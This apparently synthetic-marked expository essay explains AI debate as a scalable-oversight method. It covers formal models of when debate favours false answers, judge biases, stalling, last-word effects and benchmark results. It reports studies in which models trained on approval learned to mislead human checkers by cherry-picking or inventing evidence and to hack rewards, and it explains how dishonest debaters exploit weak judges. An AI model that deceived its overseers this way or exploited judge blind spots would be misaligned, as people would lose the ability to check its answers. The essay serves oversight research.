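# How AI debate fails: persuasive falsehoods, biased judges and debates too slow to use

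## What AI debate is and what it has to assume

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. Two systems argue for competing answers to a question, or one defends an answer while the other attacks it. A judge, which may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides who wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is an approach to scalable oversight, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), following Samuel Bowman and colleagues, defines as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs.

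Experiments since 2018 have given mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy on unfamiliar scientific topics from 41.3% to 57.6%. Most of the AI judges in the study showed no comparable gain, and a few became less accurate.

### The supervisor's problem

For many tasks, nobody can write down a formula that separates good outputs from bad ones, so developers ask people to judge them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a system's outputs, and training shifts the system towards those rated highly. This rewards outputs that look right to the rater, which works as long as the rater can tell whether they are right.

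OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case of a rater who could not tell whether a task had been done. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hold its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the person watching. The engineers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluator could judge depth. They could do that because they knew what a grasp was. It is much less clear what similar aid would help an evaluator judge a proof in unfamiliar mathematics.

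Language models show the same problem. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people check a model's answers before and after RLHF, allowing three minutes for a question about a long text and ten for a computer program. Correctness barely improved, but the share of wrong answers that checkers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on the reading questions, under one of the two reward models tried, and by 18.3 percentage points on programming. The trained model cherry-picked or invented evidence, and its faulty programs passed the simple tests that checkers tend to write. It learned to do this from ordinary training on approval, without being instructed to mislead anyone. The models were small and the checkers were hurried, so the exact figures may not carry over to other settings.

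Irving and colleagues ordered tasks by how much help a human supervisor needs. A person can demonstrate some tasks and can only recognise success at others, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. For a third group of tasks, a person would miss flaws in the answer without help. A second AI system could point out those flaws, but an alleged flaw may not be real, in which case someone has to point that out too, and so on. In a debate, two AI systems carry out this series of criticisms in front of a judge.

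### The game

The 2018 version has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, which makes the game *zero-sum*.

The judge follows a simple instruction, such as picking whoever said the most useful true thing. Zero-sum reward matters because the judge depends on each debater to expose the other's false claims. If both could gain together, they could agree on a false story that sounds consistent.

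Training uses self-play, the method behind the strongest Go programs. One model repeatedly argues both sides and learns from the verdicts. This keeps the two sides equally strong, as debate requires, because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Human verdicts are expensive, so Irving and colleagues proposed training a second model to predict them and letting it judge most of the debates.

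In this original game, debaters pick their own answers, so nobody has to lie, and the hope is that the true answer wins most often. Most experiments instead assign the sides, so that an honest debater always argues for the true answer and a dishonest one argues for a false answer. If the honest debater beats the best available liar, a debater free to choose would do well to choose the truth.

The case for AI debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own). A debate is *truth-promoting* when the best strategy for winning is to give the true answer. Whether a particular debate is truth-promoting depends on the judge and the question,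 and Irving and colleagues said from the start that only experiments could settle it.

### Why a short debate might settle a huge question

Their example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange goes on until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

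The complete case for an answer is a tree containing every argument, every reply to each argument, and every reply to each reply. A debate follows only one path down the tree, so the debaters don't list everything relevant to the choice. At each step, a debater picks the branch where the opponent looks weakest. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because she has conceded that Bali beat her first answer. With two branches at every move, a tree has 2ⁿ endpoints after *n* moves, so a ten-move debate follows one path out of about a thousand, and a thirty-move debate follows one out of about a billion.

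The clearest case in the 2018 paper is counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She must say how many lie in each half of the range. She gives the correct four for the numbers below 8, so she has to claim three for 8 to 15, where there are two. Bob points to that half. Alice splits it again, giving one prime in 8 to 11, which is correct, and two in 12 to 15, where there is one. Bob points to 12 to 15, then to 14 to 15, and finally Alice has to claim that a single number, say 15, is prime. The judge checks 15, finds that it is three times five, and Alice loses. The judge has done a few additions and one primality test. For a range of about a billion numbers, the same procedure takes thirty rounds, and the judge still tests just one number.

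Bob must know the true counts to know which half to attack, so the debate saves work for the judge but not for the debaters. Counts also add up exactly, so if the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob can find it. Ordinary arguments can be harder to check. Some are *obfuscated*, meaning they contain a flaw that neither debater can locate. Others rest on many weak pieces of evidence at once. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise such evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary, but they are only confident that this works when the pieces combine in a way as simple as addition.

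They also put the point in the terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Replace the human judge with a fast algorithm, one whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, it can answer the problems in the class P. If a single AI hands it a solution to check, it can handle the class NP, problems whose solutions are easy to verify once somebody has found them. Now add an opponent. Alice wins if there is some statement *x* such that, for every reply *y* from Bob, the judge *H* still sides with her on the question *q*:

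∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow as a power of the question's length, debate can in principle solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with an amount of memory that grows in the same way, however long the computation runs. One such problem is playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns. Computer scientists believe, but haven't proved, that PSPACE is far larger than NP.

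The theorem assumes *optimal play*, meaning that each debater always finds the best possible move, with no limit on computing power. It also assumes that the judge is an algorithm that never misapplies its own rules. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes unbounded debaters as unrealistic and calls for protocols that work when one debater needs only modestly more computing power than the other. Irving and colleagues offered the result as an analogy. They knew of no theory showing that self-play reaches optimal play, and they described a way it might not. Both debaters could become honest and forget how to attack lies for lack of practice, and then one could go back to lying and win for a while. The theorem shows that a weak judge need not be the limiting factor, but it leaves open what a person can judge when two imperfect language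 models debate.

### The digit experiment, and what an opponent adds

The 2018 paper reports one experiment, on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only a few pixels. When shown six bright pixels picked at random, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debate, an honest player and a liar each committed to a digit in advance and then took turns revealing pixels. The judge chose between the two digits and was right 88.9% of the time with six pixels. With four pixels, its accuracy was 48.2% without debate and 85.2% with it. Accuracy with six pixels fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name a digit first and won if the judge made any wrong guess.

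This is thin evidence about arguments in natural language, because a search algorithm with full access to the judge picked the pixels, and the pixels it showed could not be false. One detail is still relevant, though. The liar's wins clustered on the digits 8 and 9, which means the best liar had found where this particular judge was weak.

Random pixels are also a poor baseline, because some of the gain must come from having the pixels chosen by someone who can see the picture. To isolate the opponent's contribution, later researchers compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer, possibly a false one, and nobody argues back. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone who asks a chatbot a question and then decides whether to believe it is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

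But comparing debate with consultancy can make debate look more effective than it is. In many experiments, the consultant must defend a wrong answer half the time, whether or not it would have given that answer itself. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, argue that this makes the baseline artificially weak, so they let the consultant argue for its own answer. A second comparison, with a judge who answers alone, shows whether debate helps at all. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate beat assigned-answer consultancy on every task. But when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate only sometimes beat the judge answering alone.

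### Debate in training, debate at the moment of decision, and group discussion

Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly as a training method. The judge's verdict is the reward, and after training the system answers without an opponent or judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) built a version of this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One model alternately wrote solutions to mathematics problems and criticised them, and a weaker model, which was not being trained, voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solution, its writer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Compared with training without a critic, this reduced *reward hacking*, where the measured reward rises while the quality it should measure falls, but only when the critic had a word limit. Without the limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length.

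A judge can also read a debate about a specific output to decide whether to accept it. Bowman (2023) partly has this use in mind in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. He pictures a small, heavily trained group of judges who use debates to verify safety or to check other methods, and he does not expect ordinary users to sit through debates. UK AISI's sketch uses debate both to train the system and to check its work. After training, a research paper the system has written goes through several more debates, and the developers use the paper only if it survives all of them.

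A judge's consistent blind spot is a bigger problem when debate is used for training than when it is used to make individual decisions. In individual decisions, the judge makes one mistake at a time. In training, the judge rewards debaters for the same mistake thousands of times, and they learn to exploit it. But debate is more practical in training, because a developer pays for it once and can automate most of the judging, while a debate held to make a decision takes up somebody's time at every decision.

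*Multi-agent debate* is a different method from AI debate, despite the name. Several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own, and usually vote. There is no weaker judge to convince and no reward for beating an opponent. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) presents it as a way to make models' answers more accurate. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) found that most of the benefit comes from the voting. Across seven benchmarks, five copies of one small model averaged 76.9% by voting without discussion and at best 73.8% with it. This is a good reason to doubt discussion among equals, but it has little bearing on whether an adversary helps a judge who knows less than the debaters.

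### The two premises

The first of the two assumptions behind AI debate is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute in front of the judge who decides the debate. A refutation fails if the judge can't follow it or won't believe it. Irving and colleagues worried about this, and asked what a debater could do if the opponent opened with a falsehood that the judge already believed.

An everyday example of debate failing is a patient with a cold who hears one adviser say that antibiotics will cure it and another say that they won't. The patient took antibiotics last winter and felt better within the week, so the first adviser can make the false claim in one sentence and the patient's memory will seem to confirm it. The second adviser is right but may well lose, because the correct answer requires explaining viruses and bacteria, and then why recovering after taking a pill doesn't show that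 the pill worked.

The second premise is that reliable debates take few enough resources, and settle enough questions, for people to use them. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the post that announced the paper, acknowledges that debaters need more computation than systems trained to answer directly, so less safe methods that need less computation might win out. Bowman expects a successful debate to come close to a proof, which he says makes debate very resource-intensive to run reliably. He would also have the judge leave a question open unless one side has made a fully satisfactory case, which protects against error but produces fewer answers. These precautions make the first premise more likely to hold, but they also make the second harder to meet.

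A driver whose mechanic recommends a £300 repair shows how debate can fail in everyday life. She could pay a second mechanic to dispute it and spend an afternoon listening to the two argue. She might learn the truth, but she might also end up with two plausible stories, a second bill and no car for the weekend. Most people in her place skip the debate and either pay for the repair or keep driving without it.

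## When a false answer is the best strategy: a model of debate

The hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute depends on what counts as a lie. A debater may give a false answer to the question, make a false statement while defending its answer, or argue for something it doesn't believe. Any of these can happen without the others. Suppose an estate agent tells a buyer that she should buy a flat because it is quiet, bright and close to the station. All of that is true, but she shouldn't buy it because every wall is damp. The agent has given a false answer using only true statements about the flat, and if he never noticed the damp, he also believed his advice.

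Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* that when an experiment assigns the sides, a debater given the wrong answer may happen to believe it, and might then defend it as well as its opponent defends the right one. They measured what four language models believed about 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions, then had the models argue both sides before a weaker model. The models won more often when they argued for what they believed, which is encouraging for debate. But when another model compared the arguments side by side, it gave higher ratings to those that went against what the debater believed, especially for clarity and relevance. The questions had no agreed right answers, so the experiment is evidence about sincerity but can't show whether debate favors true answers.

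If a false answer wins a debate, it harms the person who has to act on the verdict. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) built a mathematical model to work out when a debater's best strategy is to give a false answer.

### The debate game

In the model, a *world* is everything about the situation that could matter to the question. Both debaters see the whole world, while the judge has only a prior, which gives a starting probability for each possible world. The debate follows the 2018 game, with both debaters choosing their answers at the same time. After the arguments, the judge may run one *experiment*, an easy check on some fact, before assigning the zero-sum reward. The outcome is the answer of the debater who receives the higher reward.

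The *debate error* is the distance between that outcome and the true answer. If the question is which restaurant to visit, the world includes the cooking and the diner's tastes, and the experiment might be looking at two menus. The error could be how dissatisfied the diner would be with the winning restaurant.

A debate is truth-promoting in this model if the error is zero whenever both debaters play as well as possible. By default, Kovařík and Carey require this in every world that could occur. They also define a weaker standard that averages the error over worlds. A debate can nearly meet this standard and still fail badly in rare worlds. Since both definitions assume perfect play, any failure comes from the question, the rules or the judge, and more capable debaters would not remove it.

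### Revealing facts one at a time

To get exact results, Kovařík and Carey studied a simple version of debate called *feature debate*, modelled on the 2018 experiment with pixels. A world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. Each debater gets *N* moves, each of which reveals the value of one feature. The debaters never misreport a feature, because the opponent could point out the false report and the judge could check it.

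The judge knows the prior and updates it correctly on each revealed value, but treats the features as if chance had picked them, ignoring that debaters choose what to show. If the judge's final belief is *b* and the debaters answered *a*₁ and *a*₂, the first debater receives

|b − a₂| − |b − a₁|

and the second receives the negative of that. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins, so the best answer is whatever the judge will end up believing.

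Suppose the question is whether a used car is roadworthy, which requires the brakes, tyres, steering, lights and chassis all to pass inspection. The judge starts by giving each part an even chance of passing, and in fact all five pass. Each debater may reveal three facts. The "yes" debater shows that the brakes, tyres and steering pass. The "no" debater truthfully reports the colour of the paint, the make of the radio and the number of cup holders. The judge still gives the lights and the chassis an even chance each, and so ends up giving the car a ½ × ½ = ¼ chance of being roadworthy.

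Both debaters can foresee this, so the winning answer is "25% likely". The true answer is 100%, so the error is ¾. A debater who answers truthfully against an opponent who says 25% loses by ¾. If the rules allow only "yes" and "no", then "no" wins, because ¼ is closer to 0 than to 1. With five statements each, the "yes" debater can show all five parts, and the error disappears.

Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs a longer argument than the other. In their own, harsher version, each feature can take any value between 0 and 1, and the answer is "yes" only if every relevant feature is exactly 1. The judge gives this a probability of 0, so the judge's belief in "yes" stays at 0 until the last relevant feature appears. If the honest debater is one statement short, the error is 1, the largest possible.

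### A light with five switches

On other questions, neither side has the easier case, and the debate still doesn't help. For example, a hallway light might have five switches, and flipping any of them turns it on or off. The light is on if an odd number of switches are up, which is the *exclusive-or* function. All five are up, so the light is on, but the judge can't see the light and thinks each switch is equally likely to be up or down.

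Someone who knows the positions of only four switches knows nothing about whether the light is on, because the fifth could be in either position. A debater who can make only three or four statements can't move the judge from ½ unless the opponent reveals the remaining positions, and the opponent has no reason to. The best answer is therefore ½, which is wrong by ½ whether the light is on or off. The true answer to both questions below is 1.

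| Statements per debater | Car: final belief | Car: error | Light: final belief | Light: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/16 | 15/16 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 7/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In general, a feature debate is truth-promoting if each debater can make at least as many statements as there are features that determine the answer. With even one more feature than statements, the debate may not be truth-promoting.

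A judge who ends at ½ knows that the debate settled nothing, but with a different prior, a judge facing the same question can be confident throughout and keep changing answers. Suppose the judge thinks each switch has only a 1% chance of being up, and so starts by giving the light a 5% chance of being on. As the debaters reveal one raised switch after another, that probability goes to 96%, then 3%, 98%, 1% and finally 100%. After each reveal, the judge still expects any remaining switches to be down.

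Admittedly, five raised switches would be very unlikely under that prior, and anyone would be surprised repeatedly in such an unlikely world. But a judge whose prior is wrong will also be surprised repeatedly in an ordinary world.

### Stalling

A debater can also use up the opponent's time. Suppose the car was once in a serious crash, but a garage repaired the damage completely. At first, the judge considers both events so unlikely that neither affects the verdict. If the "no" debater reveals the crash, the judge's belief in "yes" falls to zero and stays there until the "yes" debater uses a statement to reveal the repair record.

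Suppose the honest debater needs three statements for its own case and has five. It can answer two such objections with one statement each, but a third would bring the total to six. Objections can also take more statements to answer than to raise. If explaining the crash takes three statements, a single objection is enough to bring the total to six. In general, an honest debater who needs *K* statements for its own case and faces *d* objections, each taking *k* statements to answer, needs *K* + *dk* statements, while the dishonest debater needs only *d* to raise them. An objection saved for the final turn is worse still, because the honest debater can't answer it unless it has already addressed the point.

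### What changes when debaters can make claims

Unlike feature debaters, who can only point at facts, real debaters can make claims and challenge each other's. In the car debate, the "yes" debater could ask which part had failed. The "no" debater would have to name one, and the judge could settle the question by checking only that part. The halving method from the debate about prime numbers works for the light, with each debater stating whether an odd number of switches are up in each half of the row. Stalling also gets harder, because the debaters can go straight to the objection they disagree about.

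So these failures depend on how little the debaters can say. Kovařík and Carey acknowledged this and described letting debaters make high-level claims as an especially promising extension. In their example, the judge can inspect one pixel of a picture that shows either a dog or a cat. One debater says a brown patch is the dog's ear, the other says it is a white cat's collar, and they narrow the dispute until the colour of a single pixel would settle it. The failures can return wherever a claim doesn't split into parts that the judge can check.

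*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a protocol in which debaters split claims into parts, with a guarantee that holds for each individual question. If the original claim is correct, the debater defending it can win by splitting every claim honestly and correctly, whatever the opponent does. If the claim is wrong, the opponent can lead the judge to a flawed part. A guarantee that honesty wins only on average would still leave room for dishonesty on a small fraction of questions. The paper also proves a minimum number of human judgements for any protocol that uses only the judge's verdicts. Its own protocol matches that minimum, so using fewer judgements would require knowing more about how the judge reasons.

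### When short feature debates get close to the truth

Even without claims, some feature debates come close to the truth early. The best case is *independent evidence*, where each fact bears on the answer separately, like items on a list of pros and cons. Here it helps to measure belief in *log-odds*. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. If the logarithm has base 2, one unit doubles the odds, zero means an even chance, and independent pieces of evidence simply add up:

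final log-odds = prior log-odds + evidence for − evidence against

Each debater's best strategy is to show its *N* strongest facts. Suppose the judge starts at zero, the "yes" side's three best facts are worth 3, 2 and 1, and the "no" side's are worth 2, 1 and 1. The judge ends at 6 − 4 = 2, which is 80% for "yes". The order of speaking makes no difference, and there is exactly one best answer.

The remaining error is the difference in weight between the evidence each side has not yet presented. If neither side has any left, 80% is correct. But if the "no" side has forty more facts, each worth a tenth of a unit, all the evidence together gives 2 − 4 = −2, or 20%, and the debate has favored the wrong answer. A time limit therefore puts a case made of many weak facts at a disadvantage.

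Strongest-first evidence also lets a judge stop early. Suppose each debater has ten statements, and after six each the judge favors "yes" by 3 units. If the "no" side's latest fact was worth half a unit, its remaining four can add at most 2, so the last eight statements can't change the winner. The same reasoning limits how wrong the final belief can be. If at most thirty facts matter, the debaters have shown twenty, and the latest were worth a tenth of a unit or less, the other ten can shift the log-odds by no more than one unit. This reasoning suits a survey, where each reply counts for about as much as the last, better than a moral or political dispute, where one new consideration can overturn everything before it.

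Kovařík and Carey's other favourable case has features of steadily falling importance. The answer can vary by at most *L* in total, and the *i*-th feature can account for at most a 1/2ⁱ share of that. A debater reveals one binary digit of a feature at a time, as if saying that someone lives in a certain city before giving the street. The published limit on the error is

L / 2^⌊√N⌋

where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of *N* rounded down. That gives *L*/8 for nine statements each and *L*/1024 for a hundred. The smaller case needs a correction, because the last step of the published proof treats *n*/2ⁿ as if it were no larger than 1/2ⁿ. The step before it is sound and supports only 5*L*/16 for nine statements. For a hundred statements, it gives slightly less than *L*/1024, so that figure stands. Either way, the debate gets close to the truth long before the debaters have revealed everything, provided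 that the judge knows in advance which features matter most.

### The last word as a warning sign

The debater who speaks last can say something that nobody will answer. Suppose each debater gets two statements in the light debate with the judge who expects switches to be down. By choosing whether to reveal one more raised switch, the last speaker can make the judge either at least 96% sure that the light is on or at least 95% sure that it is off, and so always wins.

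Kovařík and Carey turned this into a test, which measures the gap between the judge's final belief when one side speaks last and when the other side does. In feature debate, every answer inside the gap is an equally good strategy. The truth must be at least half the gap away from one end, so the worst error is at least that large. In the light example, the worst error is more than 0.45. If reversing the speaking order changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting.

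Carro and colleagues found an advantage of this kind in debates between language models. When the second debater could read the first one's argument before replying in the same round, the judge favoured the second debater. Drawing lots for the order, or having both write at once, makes the debate fair to the debaters but doesn't make the verdict accurate. A judge who sides with the last speaker is right half the time if the order is random.

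A debate can also fail without an order effect. In the car debate, the judge ends at ¼ no matter who speaks last, so the gap between the two orders is zero, but the error is ¾.

### A judge who notices what is missing

The car example depends on a judge who never considers why the "no" debater talked about cup holders. If any of the five parts had failed, that debater could have won with one statement by showing the failure. It had three statements and showed no failed part, so a judge who thinks about motives can conclude that all five passed. The error then drops from ¾ to zero, and one statement per debater would have been enough.

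The light is harder. No single switch position favours either side, so the judge can't be sure that a truthful debater would have revealed any particular switch, and can't conclude anything if it wasn't revealed. The judge would need to announce a stricter rule beforehand. For example, one debater must reveal the first three switches and the other must reveal the last two, and a debater who refuses loses. That works because six statements are enough to reveal five switches, but it would not work for a hundred switches.

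Economists studied this kind of inference long before AI debate. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who may hide facts about a product but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything hidden is as bad as it could be. The salesman then does best by revealing everything that matters, because hiding a fact would make the buyer think worse of the product than the fact itself would. This works only if the buyer can tell that something is missing. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts, which is closer to a debate with a time limit. In that case there is an equilibrium where the salesman shows the few most favorable facts, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one shown. The buyer isn't fooled but doesn't learn everything.

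Milgrom's salesman has no opponent, so the result is about consultancy with a sceptical judge. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined what competition adds. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and knows which facts are relevant and what the parties want. Without that sophistication or knowledge, competition is not generally enough, though they make an exception for parties whose interests are sufficiently opposed. Debaters have completely opposed interests by design, but in the car debate this didn't help a naive judge, because the honest debater ran out of time.

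A naive judge can also make the result depend on details that should be irrelevant. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models a judge who likewise ignores how debaters select their evidence. The debaters announce their answers in turn, and those who back the winning answer share the reward. Suppose true answers are slightly easier to support, but the debaters slightly prefer the judge to be wrong. With two debaters, both tell the truth, since a false answer from the first would let the second win outright with the true one. With three, a majority always wins, so the first can give the false answer and the others will join in. Sornwanee proves that under these conditions the debaters all tell the truth if there is an even number of them and all lie if there is an odd number.

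The result reverses if true answers are slightly harder to support and the debaters slightly prefer the judge to be right. Two debaters then both give the false answer, despite that preference. The model differs from the usual two-player game because it divides the reward and lets later debaters hear earlier answers, but its judge makes the same mistake as the judge in feature debate.

### Choosing the rules in advance

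The designer of a debate can also set the rule for winning in advance, so that the judge doesn't have to work out what silence means. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) treats a debate as a way to get information from two informed people who disagree. In its model, five aspects describe the situation, and each debater reveals aspects that support their side. *Sequential versus simultaneous debates* (Blanchenay, 2010) explains the model for students.

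A small example shows how much the rule can matter. A listener is choosing between two flats and wants the one that is better on most of five points: rent, size, light, quiet and commute. Each point favours one flat or the other, with equal probability, so there are 32 possible cases. The listener has time to hear only two statements.

- If flat A wins whenever its advocate shows any two points in its favour, the listener chooses wrongly in ten cases, those where A is better on exactly two points.
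- Now require both points to come from rent, size and light, or both from quiet and commute. A flat that is better on three points always has two in the same group, so A still wins whenever it should. Only four wrong cases remain.
- Finally, let A's advocate make one point and B's advocate make one reply. The listener accepts only size as a reply to rent, light or commute as a reply to size, quiet as a reply to light, size or commute as a reply to quiet, and rent or quiet as a reply to commute. If B's advocate has no acceptable reply, A wins. The listener is now wrong in three cases.

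Under the last rule, B's better commute defeats an argument about size but not one about rent. Glazer and Rubinstein's later paper, *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, argues that this kind of dependence, though it looks arbitrary, need not be a fallacy. It can be part of the best rule for a listener who can process only a little information.

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) describes how a judge can estimate how much evidence each side is holding back. Suppose a politician wants to know whether rises in the minimum wage have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 past rises, 32 support one economist and eight support the other, but the politician has time to check only four from each. Both can supply four, so these examples don't show which economist has more. If the politician says in advance that examples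 from countries with seven-letter names will count for more, the economist with 32 examples is more likely to have some that fit, even though the length of a country's name has nothing to do with productivity.

Heckett and Conitzer's general version ranks all possible submissions at random, and whoever submits the higher-ranked one wins. If each submission is a set of four examples, an economist with 32 examples has 35,960 possible submissions, while one with eight has only 70. The economist with less evidence therefore wins about 0.2% of the time. The politician would need a computer to rank the roughly 65 million possible sets.

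This method measures the quantity of evidence, so it fails when the side with fewer examples is right. It also needs a judge who can verify every example and will stick to the announced rule. Finding a good rule may be hard too. Heckett and Conitzer prove that even deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check.

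### Measuring how far a protocol rewards the truth

In these models, a formula determines the judge's belief. With real judges, researchers have to measure it, and they usually report how often the judge picks the right answer. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that this can be misleading. A judge who believes whatever a single AI chooses to say would score well, because current AI models mostly choose the correct answer (more than 90% of the time in the paper's school mathematics case), but would provide no oversight.

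They propose the *agent score difference* instead. Have an AI argue for the true answer and record the probability *p* that the judge then gives to that answer. In a separate run, have it argue for the false answer and record the probability *q* that the judge then gives to the false one. The score is

log p − log q

If the judge believes the truthful AI with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the score is about 0.29. The two probabilities can add up to more than one because they come from different conversations. A judge who believes everything scores zero, since lying convinces the judge as often as telling the truth does.

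For their experiments, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version without logarithms, which equals 2(*p* − *q*) and runs from −2 to 2. The car debate with three statements each and a naive judge scores 2(¼ − ¾) = −1, so it rewards the false answer. The light debate scores zero. A judge who notices that no failed part ever appeared would raise the car debate's score to 2.

The experiment used 100 school mathematics problems, with a small model as judge and stronger models as debaters, some of which had a calculator. The four versions of debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42. A judge answering alone scored 1.24, and a judge who read one argument for one side scored 1.23. Consultancy, in which the judge could question the AI, scored only 0.28 to 0.37, apparently because the questioning gave the AI more chances to mislead. Debate widened the gap between *p* and *q* by roughly seven to nine percentage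 points compared with the judge answering alone, a much smaller gain than it showed over consultancy.

More turns made no significant difference, perhaps only because the problems were easy. The method also relies on models that lie when told to, and a system with its own reasons to deceive might lie better. The reported scores are averages, so a protocol could score 1.4 overall and still reward the false answer on every question structured like the car inspection. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work also look at a protocol's worst scores, because a supervisor may not be able to risk missing even one harmful output from a very capable system.

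## When the truth takes too many steps to explain

In the models of debate above, the judge lacks only facts. When a debater shows that a car's brakes pass inspection, the judge immediately knows how much that should count. But a real buyer might look at a worn brake disc and have no idea whether it matters. Someone would have to explain what the disc does, how thick it should be and why a thin one is dangerous, and the debate may end before they finish.

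*Inferential distance* is the number of steps between what the judge already accepts and what the judge must accept to see that an answer is true. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), an essay on why experts explain things badly. Yudkowsky imagines a hunter-gatherer who has found a new oasis. Nobody else knows where it is, but the whole band knows what an oasis is and why people drink water, so the hunter-gatherer only has to give directions. A biologist can likewise persuade a physicist just by saying that evolution is the simplest explanation, because physicists have learned to give simplicity great weight. Other listeners may find the remark mildly interesting, but to persuade them the biologist would first have to explain why simplicity counts.

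Yudkowsky thinks that speakers usually go back one step in an explanation when they need to go back two or more, and that listeners take a claim with no visible support as a sign that the speaker is lying or foolish. He traces both habits to life in small bands without writing, where everyone had the same background knowledge. That history is speculative, but the definition doesn't depend on it. If he is right about listeners, they will distrust an honest debater with a long explanation from the start, because the early steps will look like unsupported claims.

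### Facts, steps and skill

Suppose a couple want to remove the wall between their kitchen and dining room, and ask whether they can do it safely. They can't, because the wall holds up the floor above. They could get this wrong for three different reasons:

- They may lack information. They know that floors rest on some walls, but they haven't seen what rests on this one. A photograph taken under the floorboards would settle it.
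- They may be too many steps away. They have the photograph but don't know what a joist is. Somebody has to explain that joists are the long timbers that carry a floor, that a joist needs support at its ends, and that these joists end on this wall.
- They may lack skill. They understand all of that, but the case turns on a calculation of how much weight the joists could bear without the wall, and they can't follow it even with every line in front of them.

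A debater can supply missing information with a photograph or a quotation. Covering inferential distance takes time. If the judge lacks the skill to follow an argument, the debate needs a simpler argument or a different judge. Distance and skill overlap, because a patient teacher could take the couple through the arithmetic, and those lessons would be extra steps in the explanation.

### Why distance can favour the false answer

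The false answer in this case is easy to defend. A debater can tell the couple that the wall sounds hollow when they knock on it, so it is only a partition. They can check the sound immediately, and the argument fits what they already think about walls. But the reasoning is bad, because a hollow timber-framed wall can hold up a floor.

The argument that debate will fail here has four premises:

1. To see that the true answer is true, the judge must first accept several unfamiliar things.
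2. Some false answer requires fewer of them, or none.
3. The debate ends before the honest debater has explained everything.
4. The judge then picks the answer that looks better supported, and doesn't leave the question open.

If all four conditions hold, the false answer wins, and debaters trained on the verdicts will learn to give it. But any of them can fail. For example, many false answers also need long explanations, and a cautious judge may refuse to decide.

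Extra time helps only if the judge accepts the steps. Suppose the judge accepts each step with probability *p*, independently of the others, and rejects the whole explanation after rejecting any step. An explanation with *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 90% per step, a three-step explanation succeeds 73% of the time and a seven-step explanation 48%. These figures are too low if the honest debater can see which step the judge rejected and explain it again, as a debate with several rounds allows.

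### Hobbhahn's critique and Shah's replies

Marius Hobbhahn made a version of this argument in *The limits of AI safety via debate* (2022), a post he wrote in about five hours as a course project. He imagines a time traveller who has to convince a person from 1800 that he played the online video game Fortnite earlier that day. An equally knowledgeable opponent argues that he didn't. The time traveller seems to need to explain electricity, computers and the internet before he can begin to argue his case.

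Hobbhahn listed six assumptions he thought debate relied on. The claim must break down into parts that the judge can check in a reasonable time. The judge must be able to understand the idea in principle, must mean well and must be impartial. The true idea must be easier to explain than a simple, flawed one, and the AI must not be deceptive.

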